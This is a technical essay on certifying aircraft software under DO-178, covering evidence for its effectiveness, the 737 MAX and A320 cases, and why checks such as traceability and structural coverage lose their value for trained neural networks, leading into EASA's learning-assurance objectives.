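The best-known evidence for DO-178 is that software rarely causes the airliners it controls to crash. The computer scientist John Rushby reported in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also largely eliminated accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, which had once caused about half of all aviation deaths.

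The evidence that process controls on aviation software prevent failures is indirect because there is no comparison group. Regulators don't let airlines carry passengers on aircraft whose critical software was developed without DO-178 or an equivalent, so nobody can count the crashes of a similar fleet whose developers didn't follow such a standard.

Aircraft software has also failed without causing a crash. In 2005, a software error on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let a navigation unit accept data from an accelerometer that had already failed, and the aircraft made manoeuvres that nobody had commanded. According to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*, the testers had not considered every possible input condition. Rushby knew of one accident with serious injuries and several incidents involving software. The software in these cases had flown far less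 than a billion hours, so he thought the true failure rate of recent software might be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

He used this figure to estimate how much DO-178B, the edition then in use, might contribute. The method starts from the idea that a program may be "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program needs correct requirements as well as correct code. Only an imperfect program can fail, so

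P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

DO-178B is supposed to reduce the first term on the right. Aircraft makers also do a lot of whole-system testing that they claim no credit for under the standard, and Rushby thought it plausible that this testing keeps the second term below 10⁻³. If the product is about 10⁻⁷, the first term is about 10⁻⁴, so following the level A list would leave roughly one program in 10,000 with a dangerous flaw. That would be impressive for any engineering method, but it is far from one in a billion. Rushby called the argument a sketch, and its inputs are informed guesses.

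According to Rushby, incident reports and anecdotal evidence indicated that essentially all flight software failures began with bad requirements and none with programming mistakes. We would expect this if the objectives work well for the stages they cover most heavily, from requirements down to code, and less well where system engineers hand requirements to the software team. The evidence has gaps, because companies don't publish their internal data and outsiders learn about a flaw only after it has caused an incident. Rushby's more basic objection, in his slides *Scientific Certification*, was that standards of this type imply that the prescribed processes achieve the safety goals but provide "no causal or evidential link" between the two.

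### Attempts to measure the effect directly

If the extra objectives at level A remove more mistakes, level A code should contain fewer mistakes than level B code. The British defence ministry produced data on this almost by accident in the 1990s. When it was about to take delivery of the Lockheed C-130J military transport, it decided to have outside analysts examine the aircraft's safety-critical software by static analysis, or studying the code without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998).

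German and Mooney (2001) described work of this kind in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, and Andy German published a fuller account in the defence software journal CrossTalk (2003). German reported no discernible difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B code. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, code that can never run, at both levels. Programming language seemed to matter much more. C programs averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with 25 for Ada and 4 for SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed so that tools can check it mathematically. About 1% of anomalies had safety implications.

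German took this to mean that even the most extensive testing leaves faults that static analysis can find. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams, disagreed. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a post to a system safety mailing list, he explained that time pressure had forced the teams to analyse code before its developers had tested it, and that most of it had not been through the full DO-178B verification process. This undermines the comparison between level A and level B code, because level A differs mainly in its stricter coverage measure and more independent checking. If the developers had not finished that work, there was no reason for level A code to have fewer faults. Daniels had also said in an earlier post, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), that the "anomalies" ranged from defects affecting flight safety to spelling mistakes in documents.

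His recollections date from two decades after the work, but he took part in it, and both accounts agree that much of the analysis came before testing was complete. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether level A verification works. It does suggest that the people doing the work matter, because code quality varied among suppliers working on the same aircraft to the same standard. Daniels himself analysed the worst program, which was written in C and had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its code didn't match the design, and the design didn't match the requirements. The best C program had a lower anomaly rate than the average Ada program.

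Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested only one objective, the level A coverage measure MC/DC. Its critics thought it found too few errors to justify its cost. They applied MC/DC to the program of about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. They first ran tests written from the specification alone, then measured which parts of the code those tests had missed and wrote more tests to reach full MC/DC.

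The specification-based tests found many errors. In one, a programmer had set a threshold to 1.7453 instead of 0.0017453. Most of the code these tests missed was for handling errors, such as switching to a second magnetometer if the first one failed. Measuring coverage also revealed code that could never run, and a part of the program that the programmers had forgotten to update after a design change. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that the additional tests had found important errors that neither the specification-based tests nor a weaker coverage measure could have found. The work took about 40% of all testing time.

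The researchers described their result as one data point and asked others to repeat the experiment. The result depends on how good the original tests were. Those tests didn't simulate faults in the data link to the satellite's sensors, for example, whereas DO-178C requires tests of abnormal conditions before anyone measures coverage. A team that followed the whole standard might have found some of the same errors earlier, leaving fewer for MC/DC. The experiment shows that measuring coverage can expose gaps in the tests that the testers had not noticed, but not how many errors remained in the satellite's software or how many aircraft accidents MC/DC has prevented.

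### The Boeing 737 MAX

Whether airliner software kept its crash-free record after October 2018 depends on what counts as a software error. On 29 October, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving a false reading. The software did what its requirements specified, and investigators did not trace the crashes to a coding mistake.

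The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal surface of the tail. Boeing first designed it to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Engineers later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and stopped requiring agreement from a second kind of sensor. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone could then activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the false reading continued, MCAS would move the tail again a few seconds later.

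Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the middle of five severity classes, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to pick out one problem from several. Before the first crash, the flight manual didn't describe MCAS. A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond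 in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

The choice of class affected almost every later step. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies only if somebody has recognised that the outcome could be catastrophic. Once Boeing had classed the outcome as "major", MCAS could rely on one sensor and required less analysis of what might go wrong. Engineers could then link each requirement to its code, test it and sign the reviews without finding a problem. More thorough work at these stages would probably not have helped, because the tests would have compared MCAS with requirements that already contained the mistake.

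An outside reviewer might have questioned the classification, but the FAA had authorised a unit within Boeing to make many approvals on its behalf. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, reported that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of it. Rushby had noted years earlier that delegation puts more people on the work and uses company engineers' knowledge. On the MAX, much of that knowledge did not reach the FAA, so its specialists could not easily see how a small function had become a powerful one.

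Warnings from aircraft in service also didn't prevent the second crash. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew regained control by switching off the tail motor. They didn't mention the switch-off or the stall warning in their maintenance report, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. After it crashed, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't correct MCAS. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened three months later.

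### The Airbus A320 recall

In 2025 an in-service incident led to a much faster correction. On 30 October, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched down without a command while cruising from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height, but the crew diverted to Tampa. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) lists 15 reported injuries. Airbus's analysis pointed to one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help move the control surfaces on the tail and wings. According to Clyde & Co, the fault could in the worst case have moved the elevators hard enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

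Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to *Single Event Upset*, by SIDC, a Belgian centre that studies the Sun, a high-energy particle most likely struck an aircraft's computer and changed a stored bit from 0 to 1 or the reverse. EASA (2026) reports that a software update had made the computer susceptible to this problem. The update therefore introduced the fault into an aircraft already in service, and the checks on the update had not caught it.

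EASA issued an emergency directive on the day of Airbus's announcement, 29 days after the JetBlue flight. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reported that airlines had to install a serviceable computer before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November. Airbus referred only to "a significant number" of aircraft. The usual figure of about 6,000, more than half of the global A320 fleet, comes from industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). In 2026 EASA replaced the emergency directive with one that gave airlines other ways to comply.

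A correction on this scale depends on configuration records. Airbus and the airlines had to know which aircraft carried which version of the computer and its software, and what they could safely install instead. They also needed a crew and an airline to report the event, and engineers willing to treat one brief drop in altitude as a possible danger to thousands of aircraft.

A large fleet is also very good at exposing faults. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, the fleet logs 48,000 flight hours daily. A fault that occurs once in a million hours would then appear about every three weeks, while a single test rig would have to run for more than a century to expect to see it once. A fault that occurs once in a billion hours would take the fleet about 57 years. Monitoring in service can therefore find many faults that testing misses, though not quickly enough for the rarest ones. It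 also finds them with passengers on board, so it depends on the first occurrence being survivable. It was survivable on the JetBlue flight, and the Lion Air crew who first encountered the MCAS fault also survived, but the information they passed on was not enough to save the next flight.

### Rival explanations for aviation's record

If airliner software is generally safe, the checklist is only one possible reason. Rushby also noted that relatively few companies develop aircraft systems, and that most have long experience and a culture of caution. Their engineers might produce good software under almost any reasonable standard. The C-130J findings fit this explanation, since suppliers nominally following the same standard produced code of wildly different quality. Rushby therefore worried about the growth of outsourcing to companies without this tradition, whose approved reviewers are outside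 consultants who may know less about the software. However, few companies had more experience than Boeing, so the MAX is a reason not to rely too much on experience.

Conservative design may also account for much of aircraft safety. Aircraft makers add backups, design aircraft so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and sometimes use a simple monitor to cut off a complex system that malfunctions. Several defences must then fail before a software fault hurts anyone. This may be why the errors in Rushby's examples caused incidents and injuries but no crashes. It would also explain why MCAS was so dangerous, since a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

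Aviation also learns from its mistakes more thoroughly than most industries. Investigators examine every accident, publish what they find and influence the next standard. These lessons stay useful because aircraft change slowly, and a checklist based on past failures works best when the next product resembles the last one. Rushby pointed out that passenger aircraft are fundamentally alike and that major innovations arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart. The software standard has been revised only three times since 1982.

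These explanations are compatible, and their effects are very hard to separate because the same companies usually have all of these advantages. The best test would compare experienced and inexperienced developers who follow the same objectives, but the companies keep the necessary data private. Rushby concluded that DO-178B seemed to work rather well, but that nobody knew exactly how well, or why.

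This ignorance matters when someone wants to replace an objective. DO-178B let developers propose an alternative method if it satisfied the "intent" of the original, but in most cases nobody had written the intent down. Rushby gave MC/DC as an example. Its obvious purpose is to ensure thorough testing, but it also exposes unexplained code, like the stray speed rule in the low-altitude alert, and forces developers to write requirements detailed enough to yield tests that cover the code. A substitute that tested the program just as thoroughly could lose both benefits without anyone noticing.

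## Which checks stop working when a component is learned from data?

Rushby's worry about unwritten intent becomes a practical problem with trained networks, because a developer can satisfy some DO-178C objectives to the letter and learn almost nothing from doing so. In 2021 a joint committee of the engineering association SAE International and EUROCAE reviewed the existing standards with this problem in mind. The two bodies published the review as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). Engineers usually call it the Statement of Concerns, and it consists of a gap analysis followed by a staged plan for a new standard.

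*Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, by the journalist Graham Warwick, reports the conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for safety-critical AI. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, makes the narrower claim that conventional methods are not sufficient on their own. This claim is more useful because a good part of the checklist still works.

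### Sorting the objectives

Dmitriev and colleagues studied level D of a standard written without trained networks in mind, so they first had to decide where a network belongs in it. They proposed that system engineers train and freeze the network, then give it to the software team in place of low-level requirements. A programmer can write code directly from the network's arithmetic, just as they would from low-level requirements. The written requirements that guided the training serve as the high-level requirements.

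Carrying their analysis up to level A gives this picture:

| Objectives | With a trained network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance, liaison with the authority | Carry over | They concern plans, versions and audits, whatever the product |
| Writing and reviewing high-level requirements | Carry over, with more to review | The training data settle much of what the text leaves open |
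| Testing against high-level requirements | Carry over, with a weaker meaning | A pass is a percentage, and nearby inputs may behave differently |
| Reviewing source code | Can be met, but shows little | The code is generic arithmetic |
| Structural coverage | Can be met, but shows almost nothing | One test can reach 100% |
| Reviewing low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency | Cannot be met by reading; tests are a partial substitute | Nobody can read the parameters |
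| Tracing requirements to the design and code | Cannot be met | No parameter belongs to one requirement |
| Showing that tests cover the low-level requirements | Cannot be met | Nobody can list what the parameters require |

The top row accounts for 21 of the 71 objectives, and Dmitriev and colleagues judged that developers can meet them for a network at any level. The only difference they noted is that configuration managers will have to handle much larger datasets than usual.

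DO-178C has an objective for data files that a program reads, such as a table of engine limits. Developers might try to avoid the bottom rows by treating the parameters as such a file. They would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a short table but which Dmitriev and colleagues considered impossible for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a level D network can meet every objective that applies to it. This is mainly because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code.

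In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a network that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and imagined three uses for it. The network belongs at level D if it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, at level C if it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and at level B or A if it guides an aircraft with no pilot. The network and the evidence about it are the same in all three cases. For level D, they could match each development and verification objective to something they had done or could do by ordinary methods. For the higher levels, they could offer only a list of remedies that still needed evaluation.

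### What counts as a runway sign

The team gave the network written requirements much like those for any other component. It had to process an image of 128 by 128 pixels within 100 milliseconds, recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall, handle at least three signs in one image, and work in normal light and clear visibility. A tester can check the time limit with a stopwatch. The requirement to detect red "mandatory instruction" signs and yellow "information" signs is harder to check.

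Engineers could break the low-altitude alert, "below 500 feet with the gear up", into smaller rules until a programmer had nothing left to decide. Someone trying the same with a sign might start with "report any red rectangle between 10 and 30 pixels tall". That rule would accept the side of a red fuel truck and reject a faded sign or one partly hidden by a wing. Each exception needs another rule, which has its own exceptions. The team's requirements cite the FAA's standard for airport signs, but that standard defines how to make a sign, not how it will look through a wet lens at dusk. No one could list the right answer for every image either, because with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, there are about 10^118,370 possible images.

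The developers used a flight simulator to make 500 labelled images at four American airports, in varied weather and at different times of day, and used 55% of them for training. They also labelled about 50 real frames from videos that pilots filmed while taxiing. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, and colleagues reviewed them for accuracy and consistency.

When the network did worse than expected in testing, the team usually found either that the training set had too few images of some condition or that the simulator had drawn the box around a sign in slightly the wrong place. Because the training data acts as part of the specification, these faults correspond to an omission and an error in an ordinary project's requirements. A reviewer can find a badly drawn box by looking at the image, but it is much harder to notice that 500 images include none of a wet sign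 at sunset, because no individual image is wrong. The written requirements also have to remain separate from the data and take precedence over it, because if the images were the whole specification, a mislabelled image would be correct by definition.

The pass mark is different too. The network had to detect signs with an average precision above 95%, which the team defined as correct detections divided by signs present. It exceeded 99% on the combined simulated and real test images. A single failed test of the alert means a fault that someone has to explain, but the sign detector can miss some signs and still comply fully, so nobody has to find out why it missed them.

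### No parameter belongs to a requirement

Some traceability checks still work. The team put the test images for each requirement in a folder named after it, so a reviewer could confirm that every requirement had tests. An auditor could also use the records to trace a requirement to the training images, and a training run to the parameter file it produced.

The trace from requirements stops at that file. In the alert, the line `alert := (low and gear_up) or test;` exists because of LLR-65, and an auditor can point to both. The network has no such line for signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall. Training adjusted all the parameters together, so a single parameter may help to detect distant signs, reject trucks and cope with low sun. Dmitriev and colleagues write that engineers assume it is practically impossible to map individual parameters to functions. This is an unproven assumption about present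 methods, but no accepted method provides such a mapping.

The bigger loss is the ability to trace upwards from the code. In the alert, that tracing exposed a leftover rule that silenced the warning at high speed. If every sign in the training images stood on green grass, the network might learn to rely partly on the grass, a rule that nobody asked for. Test images from the same simulator would also have grass, so the tests would all pass. Nobody could trace the rule upwards because it would be spread across thousands of numbers, and the first hint of it might be a missed sign at a snow-covered airport.

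### One test can cover all the code

Structural coverage was the second defence against a rule of that sort, and it fails in a peculiar way. The code for one unit of a typical network does little more than this:

`for i in 1 .. n loop total := total + weight(i) * input(i); end loop;`

`if total > 0 then output := total; else output := 0.0; end if;`

The program repeats these lines for every unit, so a single image runs every statement. With thousands of units, some totals will be above zero and others below, so the same image also exercises both outcomes of the `if` decision. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more, and one test reaches 100% on all three of DO-178C's coverage measures.

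A neural network's code coverage would be just as high if someone replaced its parameters with ones trained to tell cats from dogs. Coverage tools measure which branches of the code have been exercised, and those branches determine most of the behaviour of ordinary software, but a network's behaviour lies mostly in its parameters, which the tools do not examine. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore call the coverage objectives achievable but not representative.

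An engineer could instead record which units are switched on, meaning their totals are above zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs, so a pattern is a fair counterpart to one path through an ordinary program. But a network with only 300 such units allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Testing a billion of them per second would take more than 10^73 years. Many patterns can never occur with a given set of parameters, but identifying them is hard. The obvious measures are therefore either met by a single image or impossible to meet.

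### Neuron coverage

Researchers have spent almost a decade looking for a useful measure between these extremes. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed the first, neuron coverage, which is the share of units whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test. They found that on most of their networks one random input gave 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage, so more tests could at least raise the new measure.

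They also built a tool to raise the share of units that tests switch on. The tool takes several networks trained for the same job and an input on which they agree. Keeping the networks' parameters fixed, it changes the input step by step to switch on unused units and make one network disagree with the others. If one steers left while the rest steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so the tool can find likely errors without anyone labelling the image. Across 15 networks it found thousands of errors, on average about one per second on a laptop. In one case, a self-driving network correctly turned left, but turned right into a guardrail when the same image was slightly darker.

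Those results made neuron coverage popular, but they don't show that coverage finds faults, because the tool was also searching directly for disagreement. Later studies examined that link, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whose title states its finding. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) checked the link more directly, using unmanipulated images. The researchers grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. They then drew 60 random test sets of a given size and measured whether the sets with higher coverage also contained more faults.

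Neuron coverage had a statistically significant correlation with faults in 2 of 20 comparisons, which covered four network-dataset pairings at five test-set sizes each. Chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how varied the images were, which ignores the internals of the network under test, did better on the same pairings, but its correlations of 0.25 to 0.39 are still weak support for a safety argument.

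Newer measures have other problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage, one of the leading measures, which is based on how widely the units' outputs vary. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce coverage. The measure's inventors avoided this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, it varied by more than 10% when they shuffled the same images. The score also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell when to stop testing and an auditor has no figure to check against.

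Kim and colleagues also cite work by Harel and others in which raising neuron coverage produced less natural images and sometimes coincided with finding fewer faults. They note that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults in networks, so researchers judge most measures on deliberately manipulated images. Kim and colleagues instead planted faults, making 101 faulty versions of networks by imitating common developer mistakes. A standard set of 10,000 test images exposed only 44 of them. Some of the other 57 may have been harmless, but a test set of that size would look thorough to most reviewers. Researchers still regularly propose new measures, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to language models.

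Structural coverage doesn't predict faults especially well in ordinary code either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites studies in which the share of planted faults that tests detect was a better predictor than statement or branch coverage. But in DO-178C, much of the value of coverage comes from finding out why the tests missed a line. An engineer can't do this for a neuron that never activates during testing, because it has no requirement to look up and nobody can say whether it is useless or essential in fog. Even a neuron measure that predicted faults well wouldn't explain why the tests missed a neuron.

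### Small changes and unfamiliar conditions

Testers of ordinary software keep the number of tests manageable by grouping inputs that the program treats alike. The alert compares height with 500 feet, so a tester can try 499, 500 and 501 and reasonably assume that 320 will behave like 499, because both heights take the same branch in the code.

Nothing comparable justifies letting one tested input stand for similar ones when the component is a network. Suppose a unit is connected to all 49,152 colour values in one of the runway images, on a scale from 0 to 1, with parameters averaging 0.01 in size. Changing one value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, shifts the unit's total by about 0.00004. Changing every value by that amount, each in the direction that raises the total, shifts it by about 1.9. That could easily be enough to switch the unit on, although a person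 would see no difference between the images. Dirt and glare rarely change so many values in the directions that add up, and Pei and colleagues found their darker road image by searching for it. Such examples therefore show that failures exist close to inputs the network handles correctly, but not how often an aircraft would meet one. A tester still can't assume that a network that passes on one image will pass on similar ones. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that grouping inputs in the conventional way is not practical for networks.

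Unfamiliar conditions cause a different problem. A programmer can make the alert report a fault when the height sensor goes dead. A network computes an answer for any image, including types absent from its training, and the answer may come with a high score. The runway team tested for this using images with poor light, low visibility, and objects that carried text but weren't signs. The network passed if it reported nothing or correctly identified a sign. These tests are useful, but they cover only conditions that somebody thought of.

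### Fixing one error can move others

The programmer repaired the alert's test button by moving only a pair of brackets, and reviewers could see what else that might affect. The runway team corrected errors by changing the training images and retraining, which can change any parameter in the network.

In the 2021 study of test diversity, retraining a network on one group of misclassified images also changed its results on other groups. To check that the groups represented different faults, the researchers retrained two networks on 85% of one group at a time and tested them on the rest of the misclassified images. On average, the retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group correctly, so the repair failed for about a third of the images it targeted. In the other groups, 28% and 30% of the images changed from wrong to right.

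Those side effects were improvements, but the figures cover only images that the networks had got wrong before. An engineer who couldn't have predicted the improvements also couldn't have ruled out new errors among the images that the networks had got right. A change impact analysis normally lets the developer keep the evidence for parts that a correction can't affect, but after retraining there may be no such parts. The developer can rerun every test, which often takes little time or money for a network, but the results apply only to the images in the test set. Configuration management still helps, because the developer can go back to the exact parameters that passed before.

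### Trained networks are not random

People often doubt networks for a simpler reason, that they are "non-deterministic". EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the joint committee, states on its web page that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a trained network does not satisfy this assumption.

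A frozen model on suitable hardware gives the same results when a test is repeated. Kim and colleagues showed this while studying the effect of test order. When they ran the same images in the same order through three image-recognition networks, a coverage score calculated from the outputs of the networks' units did not vary between runs. Shuffling the images changed the score only because of how the coverage measure worked.

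People understandably mistake a trained network's behavior for random, for several reasons. Training involves chance, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random, so two training runs produce two different networks. But the developer picks one of them, freezes it and submits it for approval. A network may also report "sign: 0.93", which looks random, although the same image will give 0.93 every time. Some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding, but engineers can prevent this. Many language models choose their words partly at random, but a sign detector has no such step.

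*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a better description from a report for EASA, in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The network always gives the same answer to a given image, but whether it meets its requirement varies from one image to the next. A developer who thinks randomness is the problem can make the network perfectly repeatable by freezing the parameters and fixing the order of the arithmetic, but still nobody will be able to trace it, review it or cover it with tests.

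Bezzecchi and colleagues slightly overstate the opposite case when they write that such outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". The example of the darker road shows how much the answer to an untested image can differ from the answer to a very similar one.

### Ordinary requirements have gaps too

One fair objection is that this compares networks with an ideal. Traceability and structural coverage didn't reveal the bad requirements behind MCAS, and Rushby's evidence suggested that flight software failures usually come from requirements. Much of the difficulty with runway signs also comes from the task. A hand-written sign detector would start from the same vague requirement and would probably miss more signs.

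The objection is right that completeness was never the standard, but ordinary development gives people a better chance of finding and repairing the gaps. If the requirements for the alert don't cover a height of exactly 500 feet, the programmer still has to type either `<` or `<=`, and a reviewer can see and question that choice. When the training images leave a case open, training determines the behavior without anyone choosing it, and reviewers can't read the result afterwards. A gap in written requirements is also usually local, so correcting it leaves most of the program and its evidence intact. And a sign detector has far more gaps than an alert with three inputs.

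These are differences of degree, and they shrink as the input gets smaller. Some networks only replace a large table of numbers, to save memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how developers can divide the inputs of such a network into a finite grid, compare its output with the original table at every point, and store a correction wherever the two disagree. The table is a complete specification, so every valid input has a known right answer and a check. The parameters are still unreadable, but that no longer matters much because nobody has to infer what the network does between the tests. In a NASA talk on standards, Neogi (2023) recommended starting with functions of this sort, which already have usable specifications and which engineers can build and check by conventional methods.

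## What checks have been designed for learned components?

Engineers can check a network that replaces a table against the table itself, but they have no such reference for a sign detector. They rely on data instead, so most of the new checks concern the data. EASA calls the checks on the data, the training and the trained model "learning assurance". They are meant to give the same confidence that software assurance gives for hand-written code.

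EASA worked out the outline in 2019 and 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second joint project, which extended the outline to onboard computers. In March 2024 EASA published the second issue of a concept paper that breaks the process into 46 numbered objectives, from planning to integration, and suggests evidence for most of them. A third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds other techniques such as reinforcement learning.

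EASA also began turning the approach into rules, proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the proposal's subjects, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-independent. The concept paper provides the more specific guidance that such requirements need. The objectives discussed here follow the paper's 2024 wording.

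### From a V to a W

Engineers usually draw the development of a system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side climbs from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. A learned component has two Vs because developers first train and test a model on a powerful computer, then rebuild it as software or hardware for the aircraft and test it again. Side by side, the two Vs make a W. Existing standards still cover the top of the W, where system engineers write the requirements and later check the finished system against them, and the new objectives cover everything below.

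| Step | One of its objectives | Evidence | Tick or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operating conditions | DA-03: Define the parameters of the conditions in which the component must work | A list of conditions with ranges, reviewed by specialists | Tick for having a list; judgement on whether it omits anything |
| Data requirements | DA-04: Set quality requirements for all data | Written rules on origin, accuracy, labels and completeness | Mostly tick |
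| Collection, labelling and separation | DM-07: Verify the data against those requirements | Label checks, counts of images per condition, statistical tests | Tick for accuracy of format; judgement on completeness |
| Training | LM-05: Document the result of training | Error curves and scores on the validation data | Tick |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-13: Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Results for fog, snow, unfamiliar inputs and deliberately difficult ones | Tick for running the tests; judgement on choosing them |
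| Conversion | IMP-06: Verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Comparison of outputs before and after, within a stated tolerance | Tick once the tolerance is fixed |
| Verification on the aircraft computer | IMP-08: Evaluate performance on the test data again | A second set of scores, with differences explained | Tick |
| Integration | IMP-11: Test the installed component against its requirements | Tests on the aircraft computer, then with the real sensors | Mostly tick |

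The ticks towards the bottom of the table are more meaningful because those checks come after a model has been trained, so engineers can compare the aircraft version with it. Most of the difficult judgements come earlier, when nobody can yet say what the right behaviour is for every input.

### A unit between the system and the software

System engineers divide a system into software and hardware items, and each kind has its own standard. Neither standard covers collecting data or training the model, which happen between writing the system requirements and writing the code.

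The joint committee behind the 2021 Statement of Concerns is drafting a standard to fill this gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard introduces a new unit, the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides about the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a constituent as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes".

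The data processing belongs in the same constituent as the network, as a hypothetical fault in the runway sign detector shows. Suppose the training program divides every colour value by 255, so the network learns from numbers between 0 and 1. On the aircraft, a camera program from another team delivers numbers between 0 and 255, so the network receives inputs 255 times larger than the ones it learned from. Both programs meet their own requirements, and someone reviewing either one alone would find nothing wrong. If the scaling and the network form one constituent, a requirement to detect 95% of signs applies to the two together, and somebody has to test them together.

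A constituent can be larger than a software item. It might, for example, contain one chip that prepares the images and another that runs the network. It can also be smaller, such as a network that replaces a lookup table inside an otherwise ordinary program. In both cases, conventional development stops at the constituent's boundary, and the existing standards continue to apply outside it.

The slides treat a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds while accepting some error, so a "correct" detector may still miss some signs.

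### Writing down where the component should work

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a learned component must work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system. For example, an aircraft may taxi in any weather while its sign detector is approved only for certain weather conditions. The ODD can also include conditions that matter only to a sensor, such as blur from a vibrating camera.

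Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, wrote such a list when they upgraded their sign detector from level D to level C. They expressed it as requirements for the images:

| Parameter | Values the images must include |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | Fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | Dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
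| Height above the ground | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Sideways offset from the sign | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

To check completeness, EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. This list gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 boxes. A set of 500 images, the size of the team's original simulated set, would leave at least 796 of the boxes empty.

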